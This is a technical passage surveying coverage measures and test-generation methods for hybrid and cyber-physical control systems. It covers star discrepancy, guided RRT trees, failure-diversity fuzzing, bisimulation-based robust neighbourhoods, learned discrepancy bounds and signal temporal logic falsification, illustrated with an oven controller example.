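The lower bound is the largest mismatch found by checking only the boxes b− and b+ themselves. For the four tests above, dividing the range into quarters gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 0.25, and dividing it into tenths gives 0.1 and 0.2. The true value is 0.125. A finer division brings the bounds closer together but takes longer to check.

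A hybrid system needs one more step, because the same speed or temperature can mean different things in different modes. Dang and Nahhal compute the score separately for each mode q and take the average:

coverage = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q ∈ Q} (1 − D*(P_q, I_q))

Here Q is the set of modes, P_q contains the states visited in mode q, and I_q is the box of states in which the system may remain in that mode.

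An average score can hide a mode that no test entered. Suppose a controller has ten modes, and a suite scores 0.9 in nine of them but never triggers the emergency mode. If an unvisited mode counts as zero, the suite averages 0.81. Another suite that enters all ten modes and scores 0.8 in each would have a slightly lower average, although most engineers would prefer it. A report should therefore give the score for each mode separately.

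### Growing a tree of tests

Dang and Nahhal use the score to generate tests as well as to judge them. Their generator adapts the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), an algorithm developed in robotics to find a robot's path around obstacles. The tree's root is the starting state, every other node is a state that some simulation has reached, and each branch records the input that led from one state to the next.

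1. The generator picks a mode at random, with a higher probability for modes in which the visited states have a high star discrepancy.
2. Within that mode it picks a box, favouring boxes where a new state would improve the coverage, and then a random target state inside the box.
3. It looks for the visited state nearest to the target.
4. From that visited state, it tries a number of inputs for one short time step and keeps the one that brings the system closest to the target.
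5. It adds the resulting state to the tree, along with any states that the system can enter from there by switching modes.

The rounds continue until the tree reaches a maximum size or a satisfactory coverage.

The generator decides which boxes to favour by comparing the number of states in a region with the number expected for its volume. If the tree has 1,000 states, a region with a tenth of the volume should contain 100. If b+ should contain 100 states but has only 20, and b− has as many as expected, the shortage must be in the part of b+ outside b−. That part includes b, so the generator is more likely to choose b. If b− itself has too few states, the generator is less likely to choose b, because new states would be more useful closer to the starting corner.

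When the target lies in a different mode from the visited state, the straight-line distance between them is meaningless. The generator instead estimates the length of a path from the visited state to the middle of the region where the first switch can happen, then through any further switches to the target.

Such a tree could expose windup in the oven. Suppose the generator can set the reference to 0, 1, 2 or 3 for one second at a time, and the first target is x = 1.5 and z = 40. The only visited state is the start, x = 0 and z = 0. A reference of 3 brings the oven closest to the target, to x = 1.26 and z = 2.3, so the generator adds that state to the tree. If the next target also has a high z, the generator continues from that state for another second and reaches x = 1.73 and z = 3.7. After about 38 such steps, z is near 40. If any branch from there sets the reference to 1, the heater stays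 at full power for another 17 seconds, which makes the fault obvious. An engineer can replay the path from the root through that branch as an ordinary test.

Growing the tree is harder than replaying it because each round restarts the system from a stored state. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues use the same kind of tree with Simulink models in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*. They assume that a tool can observe and reset the full state, but warn that this is often difficult or impossible on a real system. Restarting was slow even in simulation, because Simulink recompiled the model before each short run. A pure delay, such as the time exhaust gas takes to reach a sensor, causes another problem because its state is the whole recent history of a signal rather than a short list of numbers.

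Dang and Nahhal prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the probability that the tree comes within any chosen distance of every reachable state approaches 1. The proof assumes, among other things, that the set of inputs is finite and that each input always has some chance of being selected. They describe such results as mainly theoretical, since nobody can run infinitely many rounds.

### Results for the guided tree

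In the first experiment, Dang and Nahhal compared the guided tree with an ordinary RRT on randomly generated linear systems. Each tree had 50,000 states. Dang and Nahhal could only bound the star discrepancy, so each coverage score below is a range.

| State variables | Coverage, guided tree | Coverage, ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.54 to 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.47 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.10 to 0.22 |

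The guided tree did better each time, and by a larger margin in five and ten dimensions than in three. But 0.55 is a low score for 50,000 states in three dimensions, given that 100 random points in a square score 0.90. A shortage of points cannot explain the low score, so the states must lie very unevenly in the box, probably because the systems could not reach much of it.

The tool also built a tree for a system with 100 state variables in 71 minutes on a 1.4 GHz Pentium III. But Dang and Nahhal could not compare coverage beyond ten dimensions because estimating it precisely took too much computation. The 100-variable result therefore shows that the generator can run on large systems, but it doesn't show that the generator covers them well.

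The second experiment concerned aircraft at a fixed altitude. When two of them came within a set distance, each turned 90 degrees, flew part of a circle and then resumed its original heading, while wind pushed it off course. With two aircraft, the tool found no collision in 10,000 states. With eight, it found one in a tree of 50,000 states that took ten minutes to build, and with ten aircraft it found another in 14 minutes. Dang and Nahhal did not run an unguided search on this system, so ordinary random testing might have found the collisions just as fast.

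The third system was a simulated car on terrain with 100 rectangles, each with its own driving mode. When the car could move only between neighbouring rectangles, guided and uniform sampling gave similar coverage. When it could also jump to distant ones, guided sampling consistently gave higher coverage but did not always visit more modes. Dang and Nahhal attribute this discrepancy to the averaging in their definition of coverage.

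The comparisons in these experiments use the score that the guidance was designed to raise. They show that the guidance raises it, but the experiments included no seeded faults, so they do not show whether higher-scoring trees reveal more faults.

### A version based on dispersion

Joel Esposito, Jongwoo Kim and Vijay Kumar had used trees to validate robot controllers in 2004, with a score based on dispersion. Corso and colleagues give the formula. Lay a grid of n points with spacing δ over the space, and let d_j be the distance from grid point j to the nearest visited state. Then

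coverage = 1 − (1/n) Σ_j min(d_j, δ) / δ

A grid point contributes fully if a test has visited it and not at all if the nearest visited state is δ or more away. Because the formula averages over the whole grid, a single hard-to-fill gap no longer determines the score.

Suppose the four tests are at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and the grid points are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each grid point is 0.125 from the nearest test, so the coverage is 0.5. Adding a test at 0.5 raises the coverage to 0.6, whereas the same addition lowered the star discrepancy score. But coverage depends heavily on the grid spacing δ. With a spacing of 0.01, the same four tests score only 0.04, since nearly every grid point is more than 0.01 from every test. Two teams can therefore compare scores only if they use the same δ.

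Dang and Nahhal say that the 2004 work used coverage to decide when to stop growing the tree, whereas they used it to choose where to grow it. *An RRT-Based Algorithm for Testing and Validating Multi-Robot Controllers* (Kim, Esposito and Kumar, 2005) addressed a weakness in the search for the nearest state, which is that a state can be close to the target on a map but have a long way to travel to reach it. For example, a car that has just driven past the target at full speed may be only a metre away but need a long detour to return, while a slower car ten metres short of it can drive straight there. Kim and colleagues introduced a distance that accounts for the system's dynamics, and made the algorithm less likely to choose states that it had repeatedly failed to extend.

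### Scoring the variety of failures

Later work applied the idea to fuzz testing, in which a tool runs a program on many randomly altered inputs. Ordinary fuzzers often use code coverage to choose which inputs to alter further. In 2022, Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues replaced code coverage with a score for the variety of failures found, in *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They wanted a score that never falls when a tool finds another failure, does not rise for an exact repeat, and rises less for a similar failure than for a very different one.

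To compute the score, the tester first chooses what should vary, such as the position on a racetrack where a car crashes. The tool places a bell curve with an area of 1 at each crash position, and the score is the area under the outline of all the curves together. With crashes at 20% and 60% of the lap, the curves hardly overlap and the score is 2.0. A third crash at 25% raises the score to only 2.595, because its curve overlaps the one at 20%.

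The overlap depends on the width of the curves, which the tester also has to choose. The curves in that example have a standard deviation of about 3. With a standard deviation of 1, the third crash would have added 0.99 instead of 0.595. Sheikhi and colleagues tried several widths and found that the width changed the scores but not the ranking of the methods.

The CPSFuzz tool picks an input sequence it has rarely used and finds the part of the track with the lowest score. It then inserts, removes or replaces commands only in the corresponding part of the sequence. If the car does not crash, the tool keeps the new sequence for further changes.

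The experiments used F1TENTH, an open-source simulator of small autonomous racing cars. The tools altered the cars' speeds to make them hit each other or the edge of the track. Each method had five runs, each lasting a million time steps, or about 2.8 hours of simulated driving. The table gives medians.

| Method | Tests | Share that crashed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSFuzz | 361 | 47.5% | 21.06 |
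| Random inputs | 499 | 84.4% | 16.34 |
| Hypothesis, which generates inputs to violate a stated property | 562 | 89.5% | 13.54 |
| Atheris, a fuzzer guided by code coverage | 635 | 44.1% | 3.28 |

CPSFuzz caused the fewest crashes but the most varied ones. The maximum score in this set-up is about 40, because a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 peaks at 0.4 and the lap is 100 units long. CPSFuzz reached about half of that. Random inputs and Hypothesis found crashes mostly in the first 40% of the lap, perhaps because a run with random commands rarely gets much further.

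Atheris did far worse than random testing and found crashes only in the first 15% of the lap. This fits the earlier evidence against code coverage as a guide for testing control software, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because Atheris also altered its inputs by shuffling individual bits and bytes. Sheikhi and colleagues blame this shuffling for much of its poor result.

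An older score for the same kind of test grouped nearby crashes into clusters and counted the clusters. Sheikhi and colleagues point out that an extra crash could merge two clusters and lower that score. On their racetrack, many separate crashes along the left side merged into one large cluster. Their own score avoids this, but it measures only failures. A suite that finds no failures scores zero, whether the controller is excellent or the tests are poor, so the score helps to compare test generators but cannot show that a suite is adequate.

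Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Coverage Explorer*, returned to exploring the state space as a whole, using a generator that combines coverage-based sampling with clustering. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) describes a search over starting states and changing disturbances that does not need a formal requirement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConTest*, used models from control theory to guide a fuzzer through the space of physical and digital inputs.

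*Signal Feature Coverage and Testing for CPS Dataflow Models* (2025) judges a coverage criterion by the faults it helps to find. On five Simulink models with ten formal requirements, tests generated to cover signal features detected faults better than several alternatives, including output diversity and Simulink Design Verifier. Research on star discrepancy and dispersion still lacks such a comparison.

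### States that the system cannot reach

Unreachable states keep a coverage score low, and they are hard to exclude because nobody knows exactly which states the system can reach. The tester therefore has to choose a box that is certain to contain all the reachable states. If the reachable states were known exactly, the tester could check directly whether any of them was unsafe.

Suppose a state variable has a nominal range from 0 to 1, but the system can reach only the lower half. A thousand tests spread evenly over that half score 0.5, because the interval from 0 to 0.5 contains all the points but only half the length of the nominal range. A single test at 0.5 also scores 0.5, so the score can't be used here to tell a thorough suite from a single test.

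Esposito, Kim and Kumar proposed tracking how fast coverage grows. They divide the increase in coverage by the number of states added, and if the result drops below a threshold, more tests are unlikely to help. Growth can also stall because the remaining states are reachable only through a rare sequence of inputs, as in the infusion pump whose behaviour random tests seldom triggered. A flat curve therefore shows that this generator has stopped making progress, but testers still have to find out why.

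Another approach is to compute a region that is certain to contain every reachable state, called an over-approximation, and measure coverage only inside it. Gaps outside the region need no tests, but some gaps inside it may also be unreachable, because the region is usually larger than the set of reachable states. *RampoNN* (2025) points out that the plant's equations might allow a state that the real software never issues the commands to reach. *RampoNN* therefore combines information about the software's structure with an over-approximation of the physical behaviour.

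A good controller makes the problem worse, because its purpose is to keep the plant in a small part of the space. For example, we can run the one-line oven controller from zero with a reference of 1 and use star discrepancy to measure how well the first five readings cover the range from −3 to 3. At a sampling period of 0.05 seconds, the loop settles almost at once and the coverage is 0.50. At 0.1 seconds, the loop is unstable and its readings swing back and forth, which raises the coverage to 0.57. Fixing the instability would lower the coverage, so state coverage is a poor way to compare two versions of a controller, although it can still be used to compare two test suites for the same version.

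### Scaling, likely failures and paths

The result also depends on how the engineer expresses the state. Changing a variable's unit, say from metres to centimetres, does not affect star discrepancy, which uses only shares of the volume, but replacing a variable with its square does. If the state variable in the four-test example is a speed, the tests score 0.875. If the engineer records the square of the speed instead, because kinetic energy depends on it, the same tests score 0.64. With two or more variables, the corner from which the boxes start also matters. One test at (0.6, 0.6) in a unit square scores 0.36, but if both axes are reversed, the same test lies at (0.4, 0.4) and scores 0.16.

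Dispersion and the search for the nearest state also depend on units, because both use distances. Suppose the oven's tree has to reach x = 2 and z = 30, and it already contains the states (0, 31) and (2, 33). The first is nearer by ordinary distance, at 2.2 against 3. But x covers a range of 2 and z a range of 60, so the first state's temperature is off by its full range, while the second state has the right temperature and its z is off by only 5% of its range. Dividing each variable by its range makes the second state nearer. This is a sensible default, although it treats the full range of each variable as equally important.

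An even spread also does not reflect where failures are likely or how much harm they would do. Control faults often lie near mode thresholds and actuator limits, and at unusual combinations of speed and load. A star discrepancy score falls when an engineer concentrates tests in these regions, as in the example of four tests between 0.13 and 0.23. Adding such tests does not worsen dispersion, so a team could set a maximum dispersion for the whole space and then add as many tests as it likes in the suspicious regions. The right maximum depends on the size of the smallest failure region that matters, which nobody knows in advance. Test generators can also combine coverage with a measure of how close each run came to a violation.

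Finally, a visited state describes a single moment, but many requirements concern what happens over time. If the recorded state contains everything that determines the future, the path to it has no effect on what follows, but testers often record only the physical part. An oven with x = 1 and z = 1 then counts as being in the same state as one with x = 1 and z = 60, although with a reference of 1 the first will hold its temperature and the second will overheat. Even a complete state does not show whether the system reached it in time or oscillated on the way. Dang and Nahhal list a coverage measure for whole paths as future work.

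*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* provides evidence that tests with full coverage can still miss failures, though it measured coverage over a grid of commanded needle positions and not over a full state space. The study classified failures by the sequence of states that led to the first safety violation. One strategy placed tests in all 5,075 cells of the grid and still missed four of these failure patterns.

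## Finding how far one test result extends to nearby conditions

A passed test shows that the controller works from one starting state. Measures of spread such as dispersion show how far apart the tests are, but not whether the system behaves the same way from the untested states between them. For some systems, an engineer can prove that a test result holds for a region around the tested state. Finitely many such regions can cover a continuous set of starting states.

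Suppose the controller and plant together obey

dx/dt = −x

and every state of 12 or more is unsafe. The permitted starts run from 0 to 10. A test from 5 moves steadily towards zero, so it is closest to the unsafe states at the very beginning, when the distance is 7. If a second run starts at a distance d from the first, the distance after t seconds is d × e^(−t), so the two never move apart. Any run that starts less than 7 away therefore stays less than 7 away and cannot reach 12. This holds for every start between −2 and 12, so a single test covers the whole permitted range.

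Each test covers far fewer starts if nearby runs separate by a factor of e, about 2.7, every second. If the tested run has a margin of 7 after three seconds, a neighbouring run is sure to stay within that margin only if it started within 7/e³, or about 0.35, of the tested run's start. Covering the starts from 0 to 10 would take about 15 such tests, or almost 290 with the same margin after six seconds.

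*Robust Test Generation and Coverage for Hybrid Systems* (Julius, Fainekos and colleagues, 2007) turned this idea into a method for systems with several modes. In their method, a test is robust if every starting state within a computed distance of the test's own leads through the same sequence of modes and is equally safe. Those starting states form the test's robust neighbourhood.

### A distance that never grows

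The method needs a way to measure distance under which two runs never move apart. Julius and colleagues use a bisimulation function φ, which assigns a number to every pair of states. If the system obeys dx/dt = F(x), the function must satisfy two conditions for all states x₁ and x₂:

φ(x₁, x₂) ≥ 0

(∂φ/∂x₁) F(x₁) + (∂φ/∂x₂) F(x₂) ≤ 0

The left side of the second condition is the rate at which φ changes as both runs proceed, so φ never grows. A function that is zero everywhere also meets both conditions, but the method excludes it because it cannot tell runs apart.

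For affine dynamics, dx/dt = Ax + b, a quadratic form will do:

φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ M (x₁ − x₂)

M is a matrix that weights some directions more than others, chosen so that φ is never negative. The constant b cancels when we subtract one run from the other, so φ never grows if vᵀ(AᵀM + MA)v ≤ 0 for every vector v. A suitable M exists only if the dynamics are stable. The states within a given φ of the tested state form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions.

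The oven with the integrator shows why each mode may need its own function. Take two runs with the same reference, and let a be the difference in temperature and b the difference in the stored value z. If we treat the controller as continuous, then while the heater is within its limits

da/dt = −22a + b and db/dt = −a

The squared distance a² + b² changes at the rate −44a², so it never grows. With the heater stuck at full power, the equations become

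da/dt = −a and db/dt = −a

The function for this mode can be a² + (b − a)², which never grows because b − a stays constant while a shrinks. We can't use a² + b² here because it can grow, for example when a = 1 and b = −2.

### Working backwards through the mode switches

With a function φ for each mode, the tester simulates one run and looks for the smallest value of φ between that run and any state that is unsafe or where the system would switch to the wrong mode. This value sets the size of the neighbourhood.

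Neighbouring runs may reach the correct switch later than the tested run. The method therefore continues to simulate the old mode's equation briefly past the switch, until the whole neighbourhood has crossed the boundary. This also bounds how late a neighbouring run can switch, and a similar calculation bounds how early.

If a run passes through several modes, whether it crosses a boundary safely depends on what happens afterwards. The algorithm therefore starts at the end:

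1. In the final mode, find the smallest φ between the run and any unsafe state or exit from the mode. This gives the size of the neighbourhood on entry to that mode.
2. Find the part of the preceding switching boundary that leads into this neighbourhood, and treat the rest of the boundary as forbidden.
3. In the preceding mode, find the smallest φ between the run and any unsafe state, wrong switch or forbidden part of the boundary, and allow for late arrivals.
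4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first mode.

For example, a robot drives east at 1 metre per second, crosses a line 10 metres ahead and continues east at half that speed. Beyond the line, an obstacle lies 2 metres north of its path. If the robot crosses the line more than 1 metre north of this path, it enters a different mode and turns north. Two robots in the same mode keep a constant distance from each other, so ordinary distance works as the bisimulation function.

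The obstacle limits the margin to 2 metres in the final mode. In the first mode, the wrong switch is 1 metre from the path, so the margin drops to 1 metre. The system will therefore enter the correct mode after 9 to 11 seconds and pass the obstacle safely whenever it starts less than 1 metre from the tested starting point.

The guarantee covers only the length of time tested. A one-second test of the oven would not reveal windup in the tested run or in neighbouring runs.

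### Coverage on a navigation benchmark

Julius and colleagues tried the method on a simulated object that moves across a map of nine squares. Each square is a separate mode that pushes the object towards a set velocity, so the object switches modes whenever it crosses a border. One square is unsafe and another is the goal. The state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity.

| Starting conditions | Tests | Result |
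|---|---|---|
| Positions in a square with sides of 1, fixed velocity | 25 | 48% covered |
| Positions in a square with sides of 0.6, fixed velocity | 9 | 72% covered |
| Second map, range of velocities | 10 | Proved unsafe |
| Third map, range of velocities | 300 | 7% covered |

The percentages are underestimates because the program counted only the largest ellipsoid that fitted inside both the neighbourhood and the starting set. Computing the exact overlap was too hard. In the second row, the nine neighbourhoods visibly covered the whole square, but the program reported 72%. The last row is more discouraging, because 300 passed tests fell far short of showing that the case was safe, which another tool had already proved.

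In the first row, runs that started in different parts of the square went through different sequences of modes. A run that starts near the line dividing these parts passes close to a wrong switch, so its neighbourhood is tiny, and on the line itself the neighbourhood has zero size. A finite number of neighbourhoods therefore cannot cover the whole square, even if both sequences are safe.

*Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by following a set of states instead of one run. When the set crosses into several modes, the method splits it and follows each fragment. Finitely many certificates can then cover infinitely many starting boxes. The method certified the entire chosen range of starts in all three systems tried, including a swarm of magnetically driven microrobots.

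### Estimating the neighbourhood from sensitivity

Many nonlinear systems have no convenient bisimulation function. Dang, Donzé and colleagues (2008), in *Sensitive State-Space Exploration*, estimate how nearby runs move instead. Their tool computes a sensitivity matrix S(t), which holds the rate at which each state variable at time t changes with each starting value. If the tested run goes from x₀ to x(t), the estimate for a nearby start y₀ is

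y(t) ≈ x(t) + S(t)(y₀ − x₀)

The matrix S starts as the identity and obeys dS/dt = J S, where J contains the derivatives of the system's equations along the run. A numerical solver can compute S together with the run.

The estimate is exact for affine dynamics but can be wrong for others. For example, if dx/dt = x², a system that starts at 0.5 reaches 1 after one second, and S is 4. For a start at 0.6, the estimate is therefore 1.4, but the true value is 1.5. If states above 1.45 were unsafe, the estimate would wrongly classify the start at 0.6 as safe. Halving the size of the neighbourhood cuts this error to roughly a quarter.

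Dang and colleagues add the estimate to Dang and Nahhal's guided tree. Whenever the tree comes close to an unsafe state, the tool estimates which states could have resulted from slightly different starts and inputs along the same path. If any are unsafe, it reports that the system is "not robustly safe". This is weaker than a failed test, because the tool has not found an input that causes the failure, and there may not be one.

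In one experiment, a simplified four-rotor helicopter had to keep its tilt below 0.15 radians despite errors in its measured rate of rotation. The tool reported that the helicopter was not robustly safe. It gave the same result for a linear system with 200 state variables after about 125 steps, in two seconds, while the ordinary guided tree found no violation in 50,000 steps. With 100 variables, the gap was much smaller, at 9,920 steps against 11,152. The comparison is also biased towards the new tool, because the ordinary tree had to find an actual violation.

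### Timing requirements and uncertain parameters

Many requirements concern timing as well as safety, and engineers rarely know every property of the plant exactly. *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) addresses both problems for linear systems whose parameters are uncertain and may vary during a run. Requirements are written in metric temporal logic (MTL), a formal language for statements such as "the voltage settles within three seconds". The margin is then how far a signal could shift and still satisfy the requirement, rather than the distance to an unsafe state. This is the idea behind robustness values.

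One way to deal with uncertain parameters is to choose a typical value for each and compute a bound δ such that every run of the uncertain system stays within δ of some run of the typical system. The requirement can then be tightened by δ and checked on the typical system alone. For example, if a voltage must not exceed 2 and δ is 0.11, the typical system must stay at or below 1.89.

Their main example is an electrical line with ten state variables, in which the capacitance of each of five sections is uncertain by about 0.5%. No voltage may exceed 2, and the output must settle between 0.8 and 1.2 within three time units. They proved this for four ranges of starting voltage:

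| Starting voltages | δ | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.112 | 1 |
| −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.115 | 1 |
| −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.120 | 33 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.128 | 1,057 |

In the last row, the output of the typical system must settle between 0.93 and 1.07. That leaves each simulation less margin, and the simulations have more starting voltages to cover. The number of conditions on the bisimulation function also doubles with each added uncertain parameter, from 32 for five parameters to more than a million for twenty.

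The same method can prove requirements for some nonlinear systems. In a second example, Fainekos and Pappas replaced a squared sine, which always lies between 0 and 1, with an uncertain parameter in that range. Every run of the original system is also a run of the new one, so 13 simulations were enough to prove the requirement for both.

### Trusting the model

If robust neighbourhoods cover all the permitted starts and every test passes, the model is correct for those starts over the length of the tests. Goodenough and Gerhart's ideal is a suite that implies correctness when it passes, and this kind of coverage comes closer to it than code coverage or any measure of spread. Effective feedback lowers state coverage, but it helps here by enlarging robust neighbourhoods when it draws nearby runs together.

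However, the proof applies to the model, which may leave out the fault. If we treat the one-line oven controller as continuous, nearby runs converge quickly, and one test can cover a wide range of starting states. But with a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, the real loop is unstable, so nearby runs move apart. If the model included the sampling period, no useful bisimulation function would exist, and we would discover the problem. The model therefore has to include the software's timing and actuator limits as well as the physics of the plant.

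Engineers do not need the system to be stable if they can bound how fast runs separate. Such a bound is called a discrepancy function, and earlier tools needed the user to supply one. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, compute it automatically along each simulation from the derivatives of the system's equations. Their bound may grow with time, so it also works for unstable systems, but the neighbourhoods shrink as in the example with a factor of e per second. The method still requires the equations, which companies often do not have when the plant exists only as a large simulator.

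### Learning the bound from recorded runs

When there are no equations, a tool can learn the bound from simulations. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, look for constants K and γ such that

distance at time t ≤ K × e^(γt) × distance at the start

Taking logarithms turns the bound into a straight line that must lie above all the recorded points, so its constants are easy to find. The tool surrounds each simulated run with a tube whose width follows from the bound, and checks whether any tube touches an unsafe state. If one does, the tool splits the set of starting states into smaller parts and tries again.

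For one simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the tool proved in about three and a half minutes that two cars would keep a safe distance for a range of starting positions. When the car in front started closer, the tool found a case in which the cars came too close to each other. The proofs hold only if the learned bound is correct. With more than 10 training runs, the bound held at 96% of the points in 1,000 fresh runs, and with more than 20 it held at over 99.9%. Fan and colleagues support this with a theorem about randomly sampled points, but thousands of points from the same 20 runs are not independent. A bound that fails at only one point in a thousand may still fail where it matters, for example near a mode threshold.

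The tool also needs a description of which modes can follow one another and when. *DRYVR* assumes the mode logic is known and treats only the physics as a black box. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* calls this a limitation of discrepancy methods, since the switching rules in a large simulator may be hard to find in the code.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, show how many samples it takes to map a reachable set to within a distance r. Apart from logarithmic terms, the number grows in proportion to

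(e^(LT) / r)^n

where n is the number of state variables, T is the duration and L limits how fast runs can separate. They also prove that in the worst case no method based on independent random samples can avoid this growth. With L = 1 and T = 3, separation alone multiplies the number of samples by about 400 for two state variables and by about 66 million for six.

In experiments with simulated robot arms, halving the error took about 12 times as many random samples with four state variables and about 65 times as many with eight, according to the fitted trends. Choosing the samples more cleverly reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

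To avoid this, engineers need to know something about the system beyond the recorded runs. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys the options. Purely statistical methods leave a small probability of unseen violations. Methods based on a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how much the system's response can differ between nearby states, can give certainty for systems without random behaviour. But they have to sample a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Methods that use a known structural property of the system may need far less data.

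Monotonicity is one such property. In a monotone system, a run that starts higher in every state variable stays at least as high. For dx/dt = −x, a test that starts at 10 and stays below 12 therefore shows that every run from a lower start also stays below 12, without any measure of distance. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this principle to build safety certificates from a few recorded runs, which need not be safe. If unknown disturbances act on the system, the method also needs known Lipschitz constants. Many controllers are not monotone. In the oven with the integrator, for example, a higher temperature makes the stored value fall.

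Other researchers try to learn a distance that shrinks. In *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*, Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei (2025) construct one from noisy measurements of a network of 10,000 oscillators. They analyse each oscillator separately, so the data needed for each depend on its size, not the network's. The result is certain if the Lipschitz constant is known. But the method assumes that doubling the state doubles the next state, which is false when a controller's actuator reaches its limit.

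*Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) represents the distance with a neural network and formally checks that it has the required properties. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) uses the slack in such a check to derive guarantees on how fast runs converge and how much model error the result can tolerate. An engineer still has to show that the model's error relative to the real plant is within that tolerance, and finite data alone cannot establish this.

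## Covering the requirements

Robust neighbourhoods can cover every permitted starting state and still leave a requirement untested. If a requirement applies only after a sudden change in the reference, and the reference never changes during the tests, every run meets it. Testers can find such gaps only by comparing the test suite with the requirements. A tool can help only if somebody has written the requirements in a form it can compute with.

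### A requirement as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a formal language for requirements on how signals must behave over time. Suppose the oven with the integrator and the heating limit has this requirement: after the reference jumps by more than 1, the temperature must come within 5% of the new reference in two seconds and stay there. In STL this becomes

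always_[0,6] ( J > 1 → eventually_[0,2] always_[0,2] |x − r| ≤ 0.05r )

Here x is the temperature, r the reference, and J the size of the change in r since the previous reading. The arrow means "if, then", and the brackets give times in seconds, counted from when that part of the formula applies. Whenever a jump occurs in the first six seconds, x must stay inside the 5% band for two seconds, starting no more than two seconds after the jump. The formula replaces "stay there" with a definite time because every test ends. A ten-second run is long enough to check this formula.

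A run either satisfies the formula or violates it, but engineers usually also want to know by how much. The robustness value measures this, and is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it. A tool computes it by starting with the innermost parts of the formula and working outwards.

| Part of the formula | Its value |
|---|---|
| y ≤ c | c − y |
| not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
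| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| A → B | The larger of the values of "not A" and B |
| always A | The smallest value of A in the interval |
| eventually A | The largest value of A in the interval |

For example, let the oven start cold and the reference jump from 0 to 1.5. The tolerance is 5% of 1.5, or 0.075, so the innermost part has the value 0.075 − |x − 1.5|.

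| Seconds after the jump | x | Value of the innermost part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.425 |
| 0.5 | 0.787 | −0.638 |
| 1 | 1.264 | −0.161 |
| 1.5 | 1.469 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 1.470 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 1.471 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 1.472 | 0.047 |

"Always" takes the smallest value in the two seconds from each starting moment, which is −0.161 starting at 1 second, 0.044 at 1.5 seconds and 0.045 at 2 seconds. "Eventually" takes the largest of these, 0.045. At the moment of the jump, J is 1.5, so "not J > 1" has the value −0.5, and the arrow takes the larger of −0.5 and 0.045, which is 0.045. At every other moment J is 0 and the arrow gives 1. The outer "always" takes the smallest value over the run, so the robustness value is 0.045. The temperature could have been off by almost 0.045 more at every moment and still have met the requirement.

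### Passing without testing anything

If the reference stays constant throughout the run, J is always 0 and the robustness value is 1, more than twenty times the value for the run that tested the oven's response. A hundred tests in which the reference never changes by more than 1 at once would all pass even if the heater were disconnected, and such passes are called vacuous.

Vacuous passes are easy to detect. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, check each recorded run against a second formula in which the precondition never occurs. For the oven, that formula is

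always_[0,6] J ≤ 1

A run satisfies an "if, then" requirement vacuously when the precondition never holds during the interval in which it counts. If that interval ends before the seventh second, a jump in the seventh second comes too late for the requirement to apply. When one "if, then" is nested inside another, the tool adds up the intervals to find when each precondition counts, and it checks each precondition separately.

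The same paper has a check for formulas that contain "or". The tool replaces one condition at a time with "false" and tests whether the run still satisfies the formula. If it does, that condition wasn't needed for the run to pass. Dokhanchi and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies a formula with an "or" has at least one unneeded condition, so a suite needs more than one test to exercise all the alternatives.

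A test report should therefore give the number of non-vacuous runs for each requirement next to the number of passes. An engineer can also add a formula that requires the event itself, such as "eventually J > 1", and make sure that at least one test satisfies it. *Testing cyber-physical systems with explicit output coverage* uses a similar idea to generate tests. Its algorithm takes a list of STL conditions on the outputs and searches for inputs that together satisfy all of them. For the oven, the list might include a temperature above 1.8 and a drop of 1 within a second.

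### Searching for a violation

Because the robustness value measures how close a run came to failing, a tool can use it to search for failures, a process called falsification. The tool simulates an input, computes the value, and changes the input to try to get a lower one, repeating until the value drops below zero. For the oven, the search might adjust only the height of a step from a cold start.

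| Reference steps from 0 to | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.045 |
| 1.7 | 0.06 |
| 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −1.12 |

Steps above about 1.82 violate the requirement because, even at full power, the heater cannot bring the oven close enough to the target temperature within two seconds. An engineer might fit a stronger heater or decide that the requirement is unrealistic.

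But a search that starts with a step of 0.5 and accepts only improvements never gets that far. It raises the step to just below 1, where the value is 0.02, and stalls. Slightly larger steps score higher because the remaining error stays near 0.03 while the tolerance grows with the reference. The search has reached a local minimum, an input with a lower score than its neighbours but not the lowest overall. Practical tools reduce this risk by sometimes accepting a worse input or restarting elsewhere, but they can still miss the failure.

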